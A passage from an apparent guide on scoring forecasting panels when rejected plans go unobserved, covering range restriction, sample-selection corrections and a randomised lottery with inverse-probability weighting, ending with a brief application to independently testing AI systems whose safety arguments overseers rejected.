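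Scores may fall on a new type of plan just because those plans are harder to predict. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven AI forecasters and found that the choice of question explained 85.2% of the variation in scores and the choice of model 0.5%, though the second figure is uncertain with so few models. If all the panel members do worse, the funder should check whether they still beat a forecast that always predicts the usual success rate. If only some do worse, the funder can assign those members to other types of plan and keep a separate skill estimate for each type.

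### When rejected plans have no outcome

If the panel approves 30 plans out of 100, the funder will normally learn nothing about the other 70, so rejecting an excellent plan won't count against a judge. The panel can also look less skilled than it is, because the approved plans all had high grades. If grades correlate at 0.40 with success across all 100 plans, the range formula gives a correlation of only 0.22 among the top 30.

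Statistical corrections estimate missing outcomes from what is known about each case, but the funder can't tell whether they work without seeing some of those outcomes. *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections* (Garlick and Hyman, 2021) tests several corrections with data from Michigan, which began requiring a college entrance exam in 2007. The share of students who took the exam rose from 64% to 99%, which showed how the missing students would have scored.

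The funder can get similar evidence by funding seven of the 70 rejected plans at random. Each of the seven then stands for ten. Suppose a judge's Brier score is 0.20 on approved plans and 0.30 on rejected ones. The approved plans alone would suggest a score of 0.20, but the estimate with the lottery is

(30 × 0.20 + 7 × 10 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.27.

An estimate from seven plans is noisy for any one judge, so the funder should add more plans every year. It can also give plans near the cut-off a better chance in the lottery, as long as it records each plan's chance and weights the outcome by one divided by that chance. Some rejected plans will be funded elsewhere, and the funder can follow those without paying for them, although other funders probably picked the better ones.

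An AI company can't release systems by lottery after its overseers have rejected the safety arguments for them, but it can give a random sample of those arguments to a separate team. The team tests the systems in isolation and looks for the failures that the overseers predicted.
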